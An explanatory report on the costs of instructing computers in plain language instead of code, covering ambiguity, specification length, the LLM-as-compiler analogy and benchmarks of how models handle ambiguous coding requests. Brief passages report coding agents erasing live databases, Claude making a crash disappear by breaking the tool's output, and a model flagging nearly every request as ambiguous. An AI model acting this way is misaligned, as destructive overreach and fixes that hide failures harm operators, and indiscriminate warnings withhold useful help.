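# What is lost when people direct computers in plain language instead of code

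## What do code, queries and configuration files do that a conversation does not?

A computer carries out instructions in artificial languages. Programmers write code in languages such as Python or Java. Analysts write database queries, usually in SQL, the standard database language. System administrators write configuration files, which hold the settings that a program reads when it starts. Each of these languages has a grammar that a machine can check and rules for what a well-formed instruction does. Since the early 2020s, people have increasingly typed requests in ordinary English to a large language model (LLM), an AI system that produces text and code in response to text. The LLM then writes the formal instructions or carries out the task itself.

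Plain language lets people who don't know SQL get answers from a database, and it saves those who do from typing out queries. Less obviously, they may lose exact meaning, a usable record of what someone did and why, and the ability to check the result.

In this report, the operator is the person who directs a computer system and is responsible for the result, whether a programmer, an analyst or an administrator. A formal interface takes instructions in a language with fixed rules of form and meaning, while a conversational interface takes them in ordinary language, which an AI system interprets. A specification is a statement, in any language, of what a system must do, whether it is a one-line email or a long program.

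### One request, one statement

Suppose that the operator of an online shop's database wants to tidy the customer list. The request in English is "remove inactive customers". Here is a SQL statement that carries it out:

```sql
DELETE FROM customers
WHERE NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 1
    FROM orders
    WHERE orders.customer_id = customers.id
      AND orders.placed_at >= DATE '2024-12-01'
);
```

This query deletes from the customers table every customer who has no order in the orders table placed on or after 1 December 2024. Before it can run, someone has to make at least five decisions that the English leaves open.

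| Decision | What the formal text fixes | What the English also allows |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as inactive | No order | No login, no payment, a closed account |
| Since when | 1 December 2024 | The past 90 days, the past five years |
| Delete or mark | Delete the row | Set an "inactive" flag, move the row to an archive |
| Which database | The one in the connection settings | A test copy, the billing system, the mailing list |
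| What happens to linked orders | Whatever rule the orders table carries | Delete them, keep them without a customer, stop and report an error |

The last two decisions do not appear in the statement. A configuration file usually determines which database the statement reaches. What happens to the old orders depends on a foreign key, a declaration in the definition of the orders table that every order must belong to an existing customer. The foreign key also has a rule for deletions. Under the usual default, the whole statement fails if any customer it would delete still has orders. Under a rule called "cascade", the database deletes the customer's orders too, along with sales records that the accountants may need. The full instruction is therefore spread over three formal texts, and an operator who reads only the statement may not foresee what it will do.

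"Inactive" is ambiguous because it has two or more plausible readings that lead to different behaviour. A customer who logs in every week to browse but last bought something in 2023 would be kept under one reading and removed under another. Underspecification is broader and covers any detail a request leaves out, whether or not the person cares about it. For instance, the English does not settle whether to use NOT EXISTS or an equivalent form, and hardly any operator minds. Many omissions are harmless in this way, and being able to leave such details out is a good reason to use English. But the wording of a request doesn't show which omissions matter.

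### Five properties of formal text

The statement has one fixed meaning for every reader, because the database's manual defines what NOT EXISTS does. Two analysts who disagree about which customers it will remove can check the manual or run the statement on a copy, but if they disagree about the word "inactive", they have to find whoever made the request. Context still matters. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the moment at which 1 December begins can depend on the session's time zone setting, though the analysts can look that up too.

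A formal interface also rejects malformed input. If the operator types "custmer_id" or forgets the closing bracket, the database returns an error and changes nothing. In an essay against programming in natural language, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra valued formal texts for ruling out nonsense. An LLM accepts almost any sentence, even a misspelt or self-contradictory one, and produces something plausible. It can also reply with a question, which a SQL parser cannot do. The parser doesn't catch every mistake, though. If the operator leaves out everything after the statement's first line, what remains, DELETE FROM customers, is valid SQL and empties the table.

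Code is also more repeatable than a conversation. If an operator restores the database from the same backup and runs the same SQL statement under the same settings, it will delete the same customers. There are exceptions, such as functions that return random numbers or today's date, but the operator can see them in the text. An LLM usually picks each piece of its output by sampling from a set of probabilities, so the same English request can produce a two-year cut-off one day and a one-year cut-off the next. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) draws on an analysis by Meske and colleagues, who describe a nine-decade history in which people first set hardware by hand, then wrote in structured languages, and are now moving from deterministic instruction to probabilistic inference. Switching off the sampling would help only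 in part, because a trivial rewording of the request or a new version of the model could still change the cut-off.

People can compare and review a formal text. Version control systems, which store successive versions of a set of files, show exactly which lines differ between two versions in a display called a diff. If a colleague changes 2024 to 2025 in the statement above, the diff shows one altered line, and a reviewer can ask why a customer who last ordered in the spring of 2025 would be removed. Comparing two English requests is much less informative. "Remove inactive customers" and "clear out the dormant accounts" have no words in common but might produce the same SQL. Stored versions also supply part of an audit trail, a record from which a third party can establish who changed what, when, on whose instruction and why. The reason for a change is often found only in an email or in somebody's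 memory.

Finally, writing a formal text gives the writer practice. To write the condition about orders, a person must find out that an orders table exists, which column holds the date, and how the shop links an order to a customer. That knowledge contributes to comprehension, which is how well a person can explain, predict, correct or extend a given piece of code. Conversation carries a risk of deskilling, which means losing a skill through lack of practice, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work. Experiments are needed to establish how far this happens, and conversation exercises some skills of its own. Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, analysed videos of programmers thinking aloud as they built software by talking to an AI system. They found that expertise still mattered, but programmers now used it to give the AI the right context, judge code quickly, and decide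 when to stop prompting and edit by hand.

### Exact and still wrong

The SQL above mistakenly deletes a customer who registered yesterday and has not bought anything yet, because that customer has no order since December 2024. An operator who meant "people who have stopped buying" needs to add a condition on the registration date. An AI system might well have added one without being asked.

Other mistakes come from less obvious rules of the language. A programmer could express the same idea with NOT IN, which reads more like English, and delete the customers whose number is not in the list of recent buyers. But if a single recent order lacks a customer number, no customer passes the test because of how SQL treats missing values. The statement then deletes nobody and gives no error message, every time it runs. Checking that a result is what somebody intended therefore takes more than a formal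 text. It might require counting the affected rows before the deletion, trying the statement on a copy of the data, or asking a colleague who knows the business.

Ambiguity, too, is older than AI. Managers and clients have always described what they wanted in ordinary language, and programmers turned it into code. Twenty years ago the shop's sales manager would have sent "remove inactive customers" to an analyst. The analyst would have picked a cutoff date, perhaps after a phone call and perhaps by guessing, and a manager who could not read SQL would never have learned about the guess. A fair account of what is lost in conversation has to start from that arrangement, not from one in which every instruction was exact.

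Having an AI system write the query changes who resolves the ambiguity and whether anyone sees it happen. To write the line with the date in it, the analyst had to choose a date. Even if the choice was careless, the analyst could answer a question about it a week later. When an AI system writes the line, the code still exists, because the database accepts nothing else. It still has a fixed meaning, and changes to it still show up in a diff, but the operator may never look at it. Some AI systems list their assumptions in the reply, and may do so more fully than a hurried analyst would. Others leave the date in the code, where the operator finds it only by reading the code.

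### Three degrees of delegation

How much the operator sees depends largely on how much they delegate. When a chatbot writes a SQL statement, nothing happens to the database until the operator copies the statement and runs it, so they see it first, even if they read it carelessly. Programmers in 2022 and 2023 worked in much the same way, according to *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding* (2025), prompting for each function separately and having the AI complete it. Text-to-SQL tools, which turn a question in ordinary language into a query, can also work this way, but some run the query at once and display only the answer.

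A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands to carry out a request. *Vibe Coding*, a review of research and practice by Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), describes a cycle in which the developer states a task, and the agent reads the project's files, changes them, runs tests, and repeats until it finishes or needs a human. If asked to handle the request about inactive customers, an agent might add a clean-up script to the shop's code and set it to run every night. The cut-off date would then be in one of several changed files. An operator would have to open the diff to find it, and not everyone does. In the most extreme account that Michels and colleagues found, a programmer ran about a hundred agents on a single codebase without stopping to read what they wrote. But the script remains a draft until somebody accepts it into the project and it runs.

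An agent with access to a live system can run a command before anyone has read it. If it has the password to the shop's production database, the one that receives real orders, it can write the DELETE statement and execute it within seconds. The operator may see only a short message afterwards with the number of rows removed. Agents have erased live databases in much this way. The same product can edit files safely in another setting, because safety depends on what its commands can reach and whether it has to wait for approval.

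### How much code AI now writes

Coding agents became common within about a year. In surveys by the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, the share of respondents who used AI agents at work every day rose from 14% in 2025 to 37% in April 2026 (Stack Overflow, 2026). Agents also produced the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. Pull requests are proposals to change a project's files that others can inspect and then accept or refuse, and agents drafted 110 million of them that September. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) takes these figures from GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026).

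Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, points out that the 40% is a minimum, because it covers only agents that GitHub can detect, and that it counts proposals, not lines of code. Rojas adds that a pull request from an agent goes through the same review and merge process as any other. But many projects on GitHub let the person who asked for a change accept it alone, so that process does not always involve a second person. Reviewers also have more to check, since about 87% of agent-started pull requests touch several files, compared with 79% of the others.

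Individual companies report higher figures. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in January that the head of the coding agent at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the company's share at "pretty much 100%". Both companies sell AI coding tools. The 1,149 technology professionals surveyed by the software company Sonar estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Nobody has measured the share across the whole industry.

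These figures also don't measure how much of the code people read. In a February 2025 post, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for a way of working in which programmers "forget that the code even exists". He added, "I don't read the diffs anymore." The programmer Simon Willison soon drew a sharper boundary, which Michels and colleagues adopt. He excludes code that the developer has fully reviewed, tested and understood, even if an LLM wrote every line. Usage has since loosened. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review, found that some developers use the term for fully agentic coding, while others apply it to work that still includes inspecting and editing the code by hand. Many programmers rejected the label early on. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 72% said vibe coding was not part of their development work, Tech Brew (2025) reported.

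Willison's narrow sense is the useful one for judging what is lost in conversation, because it isolates the habit of judging a program by running it and watching what happens. That is often good enough for the layout of a web page, since most of what matters is visible and a bad version does no harm. But running the statement on the customer table is irreversible, and an operator who has not read the SQL learns which meaning of "inactive" it used only by seeing which customers are missing.

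## Can English be as precise as code, and at what cost?

An operator can avoid that surprise by writing a fuller request. "Delete every customer who has no order placed on or after 1 December 2024" specifies both the meaning of "inactive" and the date, in about half as many characters as the SQL statement. So English can be precise. The official definition of the Java programming language is mostly English prose, and programmers rely on it to know what their code will do. But it is 892 pages long, according to *Nondeterminism's not the problem*, a blog post on language models and programming.

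The sentence about 1 December was easy to write because the missing details had already come up while writing the SQL. A person who starts with "remove inactive customers" may never notice that "inactive" is vague.

### Dijkstra's objection

People who wanted to instruct computers in ordinary language reasoned that if the machine did more of the work, the human would have less to do. Dijkstra (1978), in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, replied that communicating across an interface is itself work, so changing the interface can add work on both sides rather than just divide a fixed amount between them. In the shop's case, the AI system has to infer what "inactive" means, and the operator has to find out what it inferred. Neither task exists when an analyst writes a query for their own use. Dijkstra therefore favoured narrow interfaces, which allow only a small set of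 well-defined messages.

Dijkstra also thought that formal notation helps people reason. A step in a formal text is legitimate if it satisfies a few simple rules, and those rules exclude a great deal of nonsense that is hard to avoid in prose. A pupil who subtracts 5 from both sides of an equation can trust the result without rethinking what the equation is about. As historical evidence, Dijkstra claimed that Greek mathematics got stuck because it stayed verbal and pictorial, and that Europe moved ahead only after Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and later Boole designed better symbols. His one-paragraph account of two thousand years is sweeping, but the point about rules doesn't depend on it.

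Dijkstra ends the essay suspecting that machines programmed in ordinary language would be "as damned difficult to make as they would be to use". At least half of that is now out of date. In *On the success of ‘natural language programming’* (2025), Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, replies that the industry has built these machines and is already seeing significant returns from them. Dijkstra also guessed that if people had only ever had ordinary language to instruct computers with, they would have needed a few thousand years to develop a usable formal system. Language models don't test that guess, because engineers built them using formal languages and trained them on large amounts of existing code.

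Dijkstra's claim about added work still stands, because it concerns total effort, and having a machine that handles English doesn't settle whether the operator does less work overall. His point about nonsense also stands, since a language model will act on a sentence that no rule has checked. Some of his critics accept both points. Another blog post, *Dijkstra would've (incorrectly) HATED vibe-coding*, agrees completely about the advantages of formal notation and still judges AI-assisted coding a net benefit for building applications today. Dijkstra and the post can both be right if their claims apply to different tasks.

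### The ladder of specification

*Position* (Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, tries to identify which tasks suit which language. It sorts descriptions into four levels by how much detail the speaker states.

| Rung | What the speaker does | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Overspecification | States more than necessary, for emphasis or safety | "Delete those with no recent order, not those who have ordered" |
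| Full specification | States every detail that matters in the domain | The SQL statement |
| Pragmatic underspecification | Leaves out details but has preferences about them | "Remove inactive customers" |
| Indifferent underspecification | Leaves out details and would accept any choice | Not mentioning whether to use NOT EXISTS or an equivalent |

Pragmatic underspecification covers several situations. A sales manager may have a date in mind and assume that everyone in the company knows it, or may have no date in mind and trust the analyst to choose a sensible one. Wagner and colleagues also describe latent preferences, which people discover only when they see a result. For example, the manager sees that yesterday's new customers have gone and realises that they should have stayed.

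In all these cases a wrong guess is a failure, whereas with true indifference no guess can be wrong.

### Deriving the crossover

The paper's main result compares the lengths, in bits, of English and formal descriptions. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the remaining possibilities.

Entropy is the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the exact output a person has in mind. Task specificity is how much of this information the finished output must reflect to be acceptable. If all outputs are equally likely, task specificity is the number of times the set of possible outputs must be halved to leave only the acceptable ones. A request for any poem at all has a specificity near zero. A request to reproduce one particular image has the maximum specificity, which equals the entropy.

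The translation gap is the extra length that comes from describing a specialised subject in a general-purpose language. An efficient language has short expressions for common things, but the things people usually talk about in English differ from those that occur in databases or pictures. For example, most bananas in photographs are yellow, yet people rarely say "yellow banana". The gap equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly a code designed for one set of frequencies fits another. Wagner and colleagues prove that the average gap grows as a language covers more diverse subjects.

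Redundancy is how much longer a formal text is than the theoretical minimum. The SQL statement has some redundancy, because it names the orders table three times and a reader could predict its closing bracket.

When a person directs a computer in English, they form a task and describe it, and the model produces an output from the description. Each stage can lose information about what the person had in mind, and none can add any, a result known as the data processing inequality. The description must therefore contain at least as many bits as the task specificity, and putting it into English adds the translation gap. A formal text specifies the whole output, including any parts that don't matter, so its length is the entropy plus the redundancy.

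```text
English length  ≥  task specificity + translation gap
Formal length   =  entropy + redundancy
```

English can be shorter only if its minimum is below the formal length. Rearranging gives the crossover:

```text
crossover  =  entropy + redundancy − translation gap
```

In an invented example, the entropy is 100 bits, the redundancy is 20 and the translation gap is 40, so the crossover is at 80 bits. The comparison below assumes equally likely outputs, which means there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible programs.

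| Task specificity | Acceptable programs | English, at least | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | 2⁷⁰ | 70 bits | 120 bits |
| 80 bits | About a million | 120 bits | 120 bits |
| 95 bits | 32 | 135 bits | 120 bits |

Below 80 bits English may be shorter, though nothing guarantees it, because the English figures are minimums. From 80 bits upwards it cannot be.

### How far the theorem reaches

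The crossover matters only if the translation gap is larger than the redundancy. If the redundancy in the example were 60 bits instead of 20, the crossover would be at 120 bits. The entropy is 100 bits, so no task could be that specific and the theorem would rule nothing out. Wagner and colleagues accept this condition and expect specialised languages to meet it, but it is far from certain that programming languages do. They cite research that found more redundancy in some formal languages than in English, and they do not measure the gap or the redundancy for any programming language. The deletion request at the start of this section is highly specific and still shorter than its SQL.

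The proof also adds the full translation gap to every English request, however vague. The formula gives 40 bits even when any output will do and no description is needed. If the gap instead grew in proportion to the information conveyed, the crossover in the example would move from 80 bits to about 86. There would still be a crossover, because at full specificity English would still need 140 bits and code only 120.

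Length is a poor measure of how hard or risky a language is to use. Dijkstra regarded machine code, the raw instructions of a processor, as needlessly risky because it had almost no redundancy. The repeated names in a SQL statement make it longer, but they also let the database catch a typing error. A manager who has never learned SQL can't write even a short query. Wagner and colleagues concede that learning and mental effort may raise the threshold, but say that they should not eliminate it. They probably do eliminate it for a person with one question and no plans to learn SQL.

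A more basic problem is that the theorem assumes information reaches the output only through the description. A coding agent also reads the project's files and remembers earlier parts of the conversation. If the task needs 95 bits and the agent can find 50 of them in the shop's files, the request has to supply only 45. Adding the 40-bit gap brings the request to 85 bits, well below the formal text's 120. But code can refer to existing files too. If the shop already has a stored query that lists inactive customers, a new SQL statement can use it by name. Taking the same 50 bits off the formal text reduces it to 70, making it shorter than the request again. Shared context shortens both descriptions, and the crossover applies to whatever is new in the request.

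Wagner and colleagues note that repeated attempts make English instructions wordier, because people restate and over-explain. But when an agent asks "no order, no login or no payment?", the operator can reply in two words without having to think of the alternatives. The operator still has to read and understand the question, which is the added work that Dijkstra had in mind.

### How long exact descriptions turn out to be

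Images illustrate the theorem most clearly. A picture of 250 by 250 pixels can take 2^1,500,000 forms, so singling out an arbitrary one would take at least 300,000 characters of text, about the length of a novel. People want only a tiny fraction of those pictures. Even so, Wagner and colleagues cite a 2023 study of the image generator Midjourney, which found that prompts became longer and more complex as users kept trying. Users also drifted towards terms such as "4k" that happened to improve the results. The study doesn't show that drawing the picture would have been quicker.

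In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026), the programmer Gabriella Gonzalez examines a specification that OpenAI published for Symphony, a program that manages coding agents. OpenAI invited readers to have an agent build Symphony from this document. Gonzalez points out that much of it lists database fields, formulas and pseudocode. It is still only a sixth as long as OpenAI's own implementation. When Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony from it in the language Haskell, the result had several bugs, and even after fixes it made no progress on a simple test task. This was a single attempt in a less common language, models have improved since March 2026, and the document's brevity may also have contributed to the failure. Gonzalez adds that most programs for reading YAML, a widely used configuration format, don't fully follow the YAML specification, even though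 it is extremely detailed and comes with tests.

In *Djinnlang*, Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026) measured the length of specifications that fully determine a program's output. Djinnlang is a formal language in which the programmer states only conditions on the result and an AI model writes the code. The specification of a Sudoku solver took 70 lines, and the shortest code that met it took 76. For a data compressor the figures were 81 and 72, and for an interpreter of a small programming language 166 and 187. Faster versions of the code were much longer, up to 1,440 lines for the interpreter. A complete specification can therefore save a lot of writing when the code is long because it is optimized for speed, but it saves little when the code is compact.

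### Leaving things out on purpose

Don Syme, a principal researcher at GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, argues in *On Natural Language Programming* (2025) that well-written ordinary language is now enough to guide computers through useful tasks repeatedly, and suggests that clarity might replace symbolic precision as the ideal. His *What Kind of Programming is Natural Language Programming?* (2025) compares the practice to constraint programming, in which a person states conditions and a program called a solver searches for an answer that meets them. For example, a school might require that no teacher has two classes at once and accept any timetable that satisfies this. On this view, much of what critics call ambiguity is useful generality, and doing it well often means specifying less.

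Some experimental evidence supports this. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) identified 47 programming problems on which less precise prompts consistently gave better code.

Syme is closer than the titles suggest to Wagner and colleagues, who also model a task as a set of constraints that many outputs may satisfy. But the comparison with a solver is imperfect, because a language model has to infer the constraints the operator left unstated and may miss one the operator stated. A solver applies every constraint it receives, and the school can read the full list.

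Brooker's defence starts from how people like the sales manager and the analyst used to work together. Programmers worked out what vague requests meant by drawing on similar projects and asking questions, such as whether a "daily average" meant the mean or the median. Brooker argues that people write the specification by making corrections, so critics are wrong to expect a single jump from a vague request to a perfect program and to count every correction as a failure. Once the two sides have agreed on what "authenticated" means, later requests can use the word without explaining it.

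This loop is a good answer to a theorem about one-shot descriptions, and it suits latent preferences especially well, because people can't state preferences they haven't discovered yet. But it works only if somebody notices that an answer is wrong, and a mistaken deletion is much harder to notice than a bad web page layout.

Brooker concedes the point and expects people to go back to formal languages such as Rust, SQL or TLA+ when exact answers matter. Brooker's example is Paxos, a method for getting several computers to agree on a value. Ambiguous wording in a well-known description of Paxos has caused a common bug in programs that implement the method.

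### Is a language model a kind of compiler?

Programmers already trust compilers to fill in details they leave out. A compiler translates code into instructions for a processor, and few programmers read those instructions. *But LLMs are not deterministic!* argues that language models are the next compilers, because describing a program in English is another large step up in abstraction. The resemblance is real, since a C programmer doesn't choose which of the processor's storage slots holds each number and usually doesn't care.

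Such details do sometimes matter. Code that handles secret keys should take the same time to run whatever the key, because an attacker can learn about the key from differences in timing. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, notes that until very recently programmers had no good way to make a compiler guarantee this.

A programming language has defined meanings and a prompt has none, so when a prompt's result disappoints, the tool has broken no rule. *Nondeterminism's not the problem* points to this difference in rejecting the usual objection, which is that compilers give the same output every time and language models don't. In its thought experiment, a compiler that picked storage slots at random would be just as useful, even though its instructions would differ on each run. Switching off a language model's randomness would make its output repeatable,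 but someone would still need to check it.

Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, defines exactly what a compiler must guarantee. If the original program never does anything undefined, the translated program must do only what the language's rules permit the original to do. Those rules can leave the compiler some choice, as when C lets it pick the order in which to evaluate the parts of some expressions. Suppose somebody wants a program that prints a prime number and writes one that prints 7. A translation that prints 11 would satisfy the wish but violate the meaning of the code. A language model asked in English for a prime number may print either. The rules of a programming language are often written in English too, as Java's are, though Leroy (2010), in *Mechanized semantics*, notes that mathematical definitions are much more precise.

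Trail of Bits asked three leading models to translate a C function that adds one to a whole number into Python. All three wrote the obvious equivalent. But C's numbers have a maximum size, beyond which the result is undefined, while Python's can grow indefinitely. The translation is acceptable by Leroy's definition, because any result is allowed where C leaves it undefined, though Trail of Bits concludes that the meaning changed. The C code doesn't record whether the original programmer relied on one compiler's way of handling the overflow, so the models had no way to take that into account.

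Another case from Trail of Bits is harder to excuse. Its tool Vendetect, which looks for copied code, crashed for one user, and Claude traced the crash to a function that calls itself. It rewrote the function as a loop. Compilers also do this to some functions, but they must keep the result the same. Claude's version stopped the crash, but Vendetect no longer produced any output. The crash was actually caused by two files whose names differed only in capitalization.

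Compilers have bugs too, and some silently produce wrong programs. Eline (2026) argues in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy* that engineers can find such a fault in the compiler's source code, fix it, and add a test that detects it if it returns. Nobody can yet do this with the billions of numbers inside a language model. Programmers can therefore discard a compiler's output and keep only the source, but they have to keep the code a language model generates, because regenerating it from the prompt may undo their corrections.

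*The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of language models in compilers, treats the lack of a guarantee that a model's output means the same as its input as a fundamental gap. Henniger and colleagues close this gap for Djinnlang by requiring the model to prove that its code meets the programmer's conditions and that only one output could meet them for any given input. A separate program checks both proofs. To specify the largest number in a list, for example, the programmer states that the result is in the list and that nothing in the list exceeds it. Without the first condition, any sufficiently large number would qualify, and the proof of uniqueness would fail.

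Two AI models completed every proof for the three test programs. One cost an estimated $47 and the other $1,026, including a round of optimisation. The guarantee covers the programs' outputs but not their speed. On the hardest Sudoku puzzles, one model's solver took 0.13 seconds and the other's took 47.8 seconds. The guarantee also depends on conditions written in a formal language, so somebody still has to express "inactive" as a formal condition. A version that left the cut-off date open would fail the uniqueness test, because different dates can give different lists of customers.

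## What do AI systems do with an ambiguous programming request?

Few AI coding systems run anything like Djinnlang's uniqueness test. When a request has two readings, a model can ask which one the operator means, or pick one and write the program. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring the answers, called Orchid to measure what happens when models pick.

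### Four sources of ambiguity

Yang and colleagues count a request as ambiguous only if its readings give different outputs for at least one input. They sort these requests by whether the second reading comes from one word (lexical ambiguity), the grammar of a sentence (syntactic), the meaning of a whole phrase (semantic) or a missing detail (vagueness).

| Type | Request | One reading | Another reading |
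|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Keep the strings that contain a given "pattern", here a* | Look for the exact characters a* | Treat a* as a search expression meaning "any number of a's" |
| Syntactic | "Sort the list and return the unique elements in it" | "It" is the sorted list: [4, 3, 3, 1, 2, 5, 1] gives [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] | "It" is the original list: the result is [4, 3, 1, 2, 5] |
| Semantic | Remove duplicate occurrences from a list | [1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5] gives [1, 3, 5] | The same list gives [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] |
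| Vagueness | Return the product of the digits of a number | Multiply all the digits: 3526 gives 180 | Multiply only the odd digits: 3526 gives 15 |

In the semantic example, one programmer takes a duplicate to be any number that occurs more than once. Their program drops both 2s and both 4s, leaving [1, 3, 5]. Another programmer takes a duplicate to be a repeat of a number that has already appeared. Their program keeps the first 2 and the first 4, and returns [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. The two programs agree on any list without repeats, so an operator who tries only [1, 2, 3] won't notice the difference. On the shop's mailing list, the first program would drop every customer who had signed up twice.

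Formal notation can surprise people too. Yang and colleagues expect the search expression in the lexical example to find "aaa", "aa" and "a" but not "b". Python's search would also return "b", because "any number of a's" includes zero.

### What Orchid found

Yang and colleagues started from 1,304 short programming tasks in two existing benchmarks, HumanEval+ and BigCodeBench, which come with tests that check a program's output. They used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite each task four times, once for each type of ambiguity, which produced 5,216 ambiguous requests. They also used DeepSeek-V3 to check whether each rewrite sounded natural and would affect the code. People then spent more than 246 hours checking and correcting the rewrites of 328 tasks, but did not check those of the other 976.

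Six models each wrote five programs for every original request and every rewrite. The main measure is the chance that a single attempt passes all the tests. Ambiguity lowered this chance by an average of 7.22 percentage points. The table shows each model's average drop across the four types of ambiguity.

| Model | Release | Average fall on HumanEval+ tasks | Average fall on BigCodeBench tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
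| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 7.8 points | 29.2 points |
| CodeLlama-34B | August 2023 | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| Claude 3.5 | June 2024 | 12.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | September 2024 | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 2.8 | 4.2 |

GPT-4's result on the BigCodeBench tasks is hard to explain by ambiguity. It lost between 27 and 32 points under every type of ambiguity, while no other model lost much more than 10 under any of them. Syntactic ambiguity moved the other five models' scores by about two points at most. If ambiguity had caused GPT-4's loss, its rate of conflicting programs should also have risen more than other models' rates, but it rose no faster than most. Such an even loss looks more like a fault in the set-up, perhaps in how the researchers formatted the requests or extracted the code from the replies. Yang and colleagues report using the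 same format and settings for originals and rewrites, so the cause remains unknown.

Without GPT-4's eight results on these tasks, the average fall shrinks from 7.2 points to 4.4. Claude 3.5 has a similar outlier. On HumanEval+ tasks, its score falls 31 points under syntactic ambiguity but only 2 to 9 points under the other types. The paper's conclusion that ambiguity harms highly advanced models most rests largely on these outliers, and GPT-4 is the oldest model in the group.

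### Tests that accept only one reading

Orchid scores every rewrite with the tests for the original task. In HumanEval, the original duplicates task asks the model to remove every element that occurs more than once. For a list of 1 to 5 in which 2 and 4 repeat, only [1, 3, 5] passes. Many people would expect removing duplicates to give [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], but a model that returns that list fails.

In the vagueness example, the original task is to find the product of the odd digits, and the rewrite leaves out "odd". A program that multiplies all the digits of 3526 follows the new request exactly but fails because the tests still require 15. The people who checked the rewrites were supposed to keep only those where the original meaning remained plausible, and they applied that standard loosely here.

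Part of the measured drop therefore comes from missing information that no reader could have recovered. This makes Orchid a poor test of how well models understand English. It is more like a case where an operator has something specific in mind but doesn't write it down, although real operators don't usually omit the most important word.

The rate of conflicting programs avoids this problem because it compares programs with each other. Yang and colleagues took pairs of programs that one model had written for the same request and counted how many pairs differed on at least one test. On HumanEval+ tasks, the share rose from 14% with clear requests to 28% with ambiguous ones for GPT-4, and from 7% to 17% for DeepSeek-V3. When the researchers compared programs from different models on the manually checked BigCodeBench tasks, the share rose only from 51% to 57%, presumably because many of the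 programs had bugs and so conflicted even when the request was clear.

The researchers also asked five of the models directly whether each request was ambiguous. When a model answered yes, it was right about half the time. Always answering yes would have given the same result, because each test set paired ambiguous requests with their clear originals. Claude 3.5 nearly always answered yes, flagging 94% to 100% of the ambiguous requests. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct, since *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* cites earlier research that found ambiguity in 44% of benchmark descriptions. But a warning on nearly every request doesn't help an operator decide which ones to rewrite. In the checked BigCodeBench set, Claude 3.5 flagged 98% of the syntactically ambiguous requests but located the problem or suggested readings in only a quarter of them.

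### When every attempt agrees

Yang and colleagues suggest generating several programs and treating any disagreement between them as a sign that the request needs work. However, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, found that agreement often doesn't mean the request was clear.

Richter and Papadakis took 378 beginner-level programming tasks from the MBPP benchmark, in versions whose descriptions were ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B each wrote ten programs per description. Depending on the model and the kind of flaw, all ten programs gave the same outputs on the test inputs for 50% to 73% of the tasks, which Richter and Papadakis call semantic collapse. For 23% to 55% of the tasks, all ten programs behaved the same way and failed the tests, compared with 10% to 11% under the original descriptions.

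One of their examples is an original MBPP task that was ambiguous without any rewriting. The task is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes different kinds of data, including whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the tests required the largest whole number. Claude's reading seems sensible, and as with Orchid, its answer counts as wrong because it differs from an intention that the description didn't reveal. An operator who wanted the largest whole number would get no warning from running the request again.

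Ten matching programs also don't rule out another reading of the request. If a model would choose a different reading in a quarter of its attempts, ten attempts would all miss it about 6% of the time (0.75^10). To be 95% confident of catching a reading that turns up in 1% of attempts, an operator would need about 300 programs. Richter and Papadakis estimate that generating that many for each of the 378 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost $391, compared with $13 for ten per task. Even then, the operator would find only the readings that the model produces. If a model always takes "inactive" to mean "no order in the past year", generating more programs won't alert the operator to customers who haven't ordered but still log in.

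Some clarification tools ask a question only when a model's programs disagree, so they miss cases where the programs agree but are wrong. In a simulation with GPT-4.1-mini, where a second model played a user who knew the intended behaviour, this method raised success on the ambiguous tasks from 36% to 51%, compared with 76% when the original descriptions were used. For 23% of the tasks, the system returned a wrong program without asking a question.

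### When leaving something out helps

Scores fell much less when requests came with examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5's first-attempt score fell 36 points on the ambiguous MBPP tasks but only 5 on underspecified HumanEval+ tasks, many of which show sample inputs and outputs. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, it fell 2 points.

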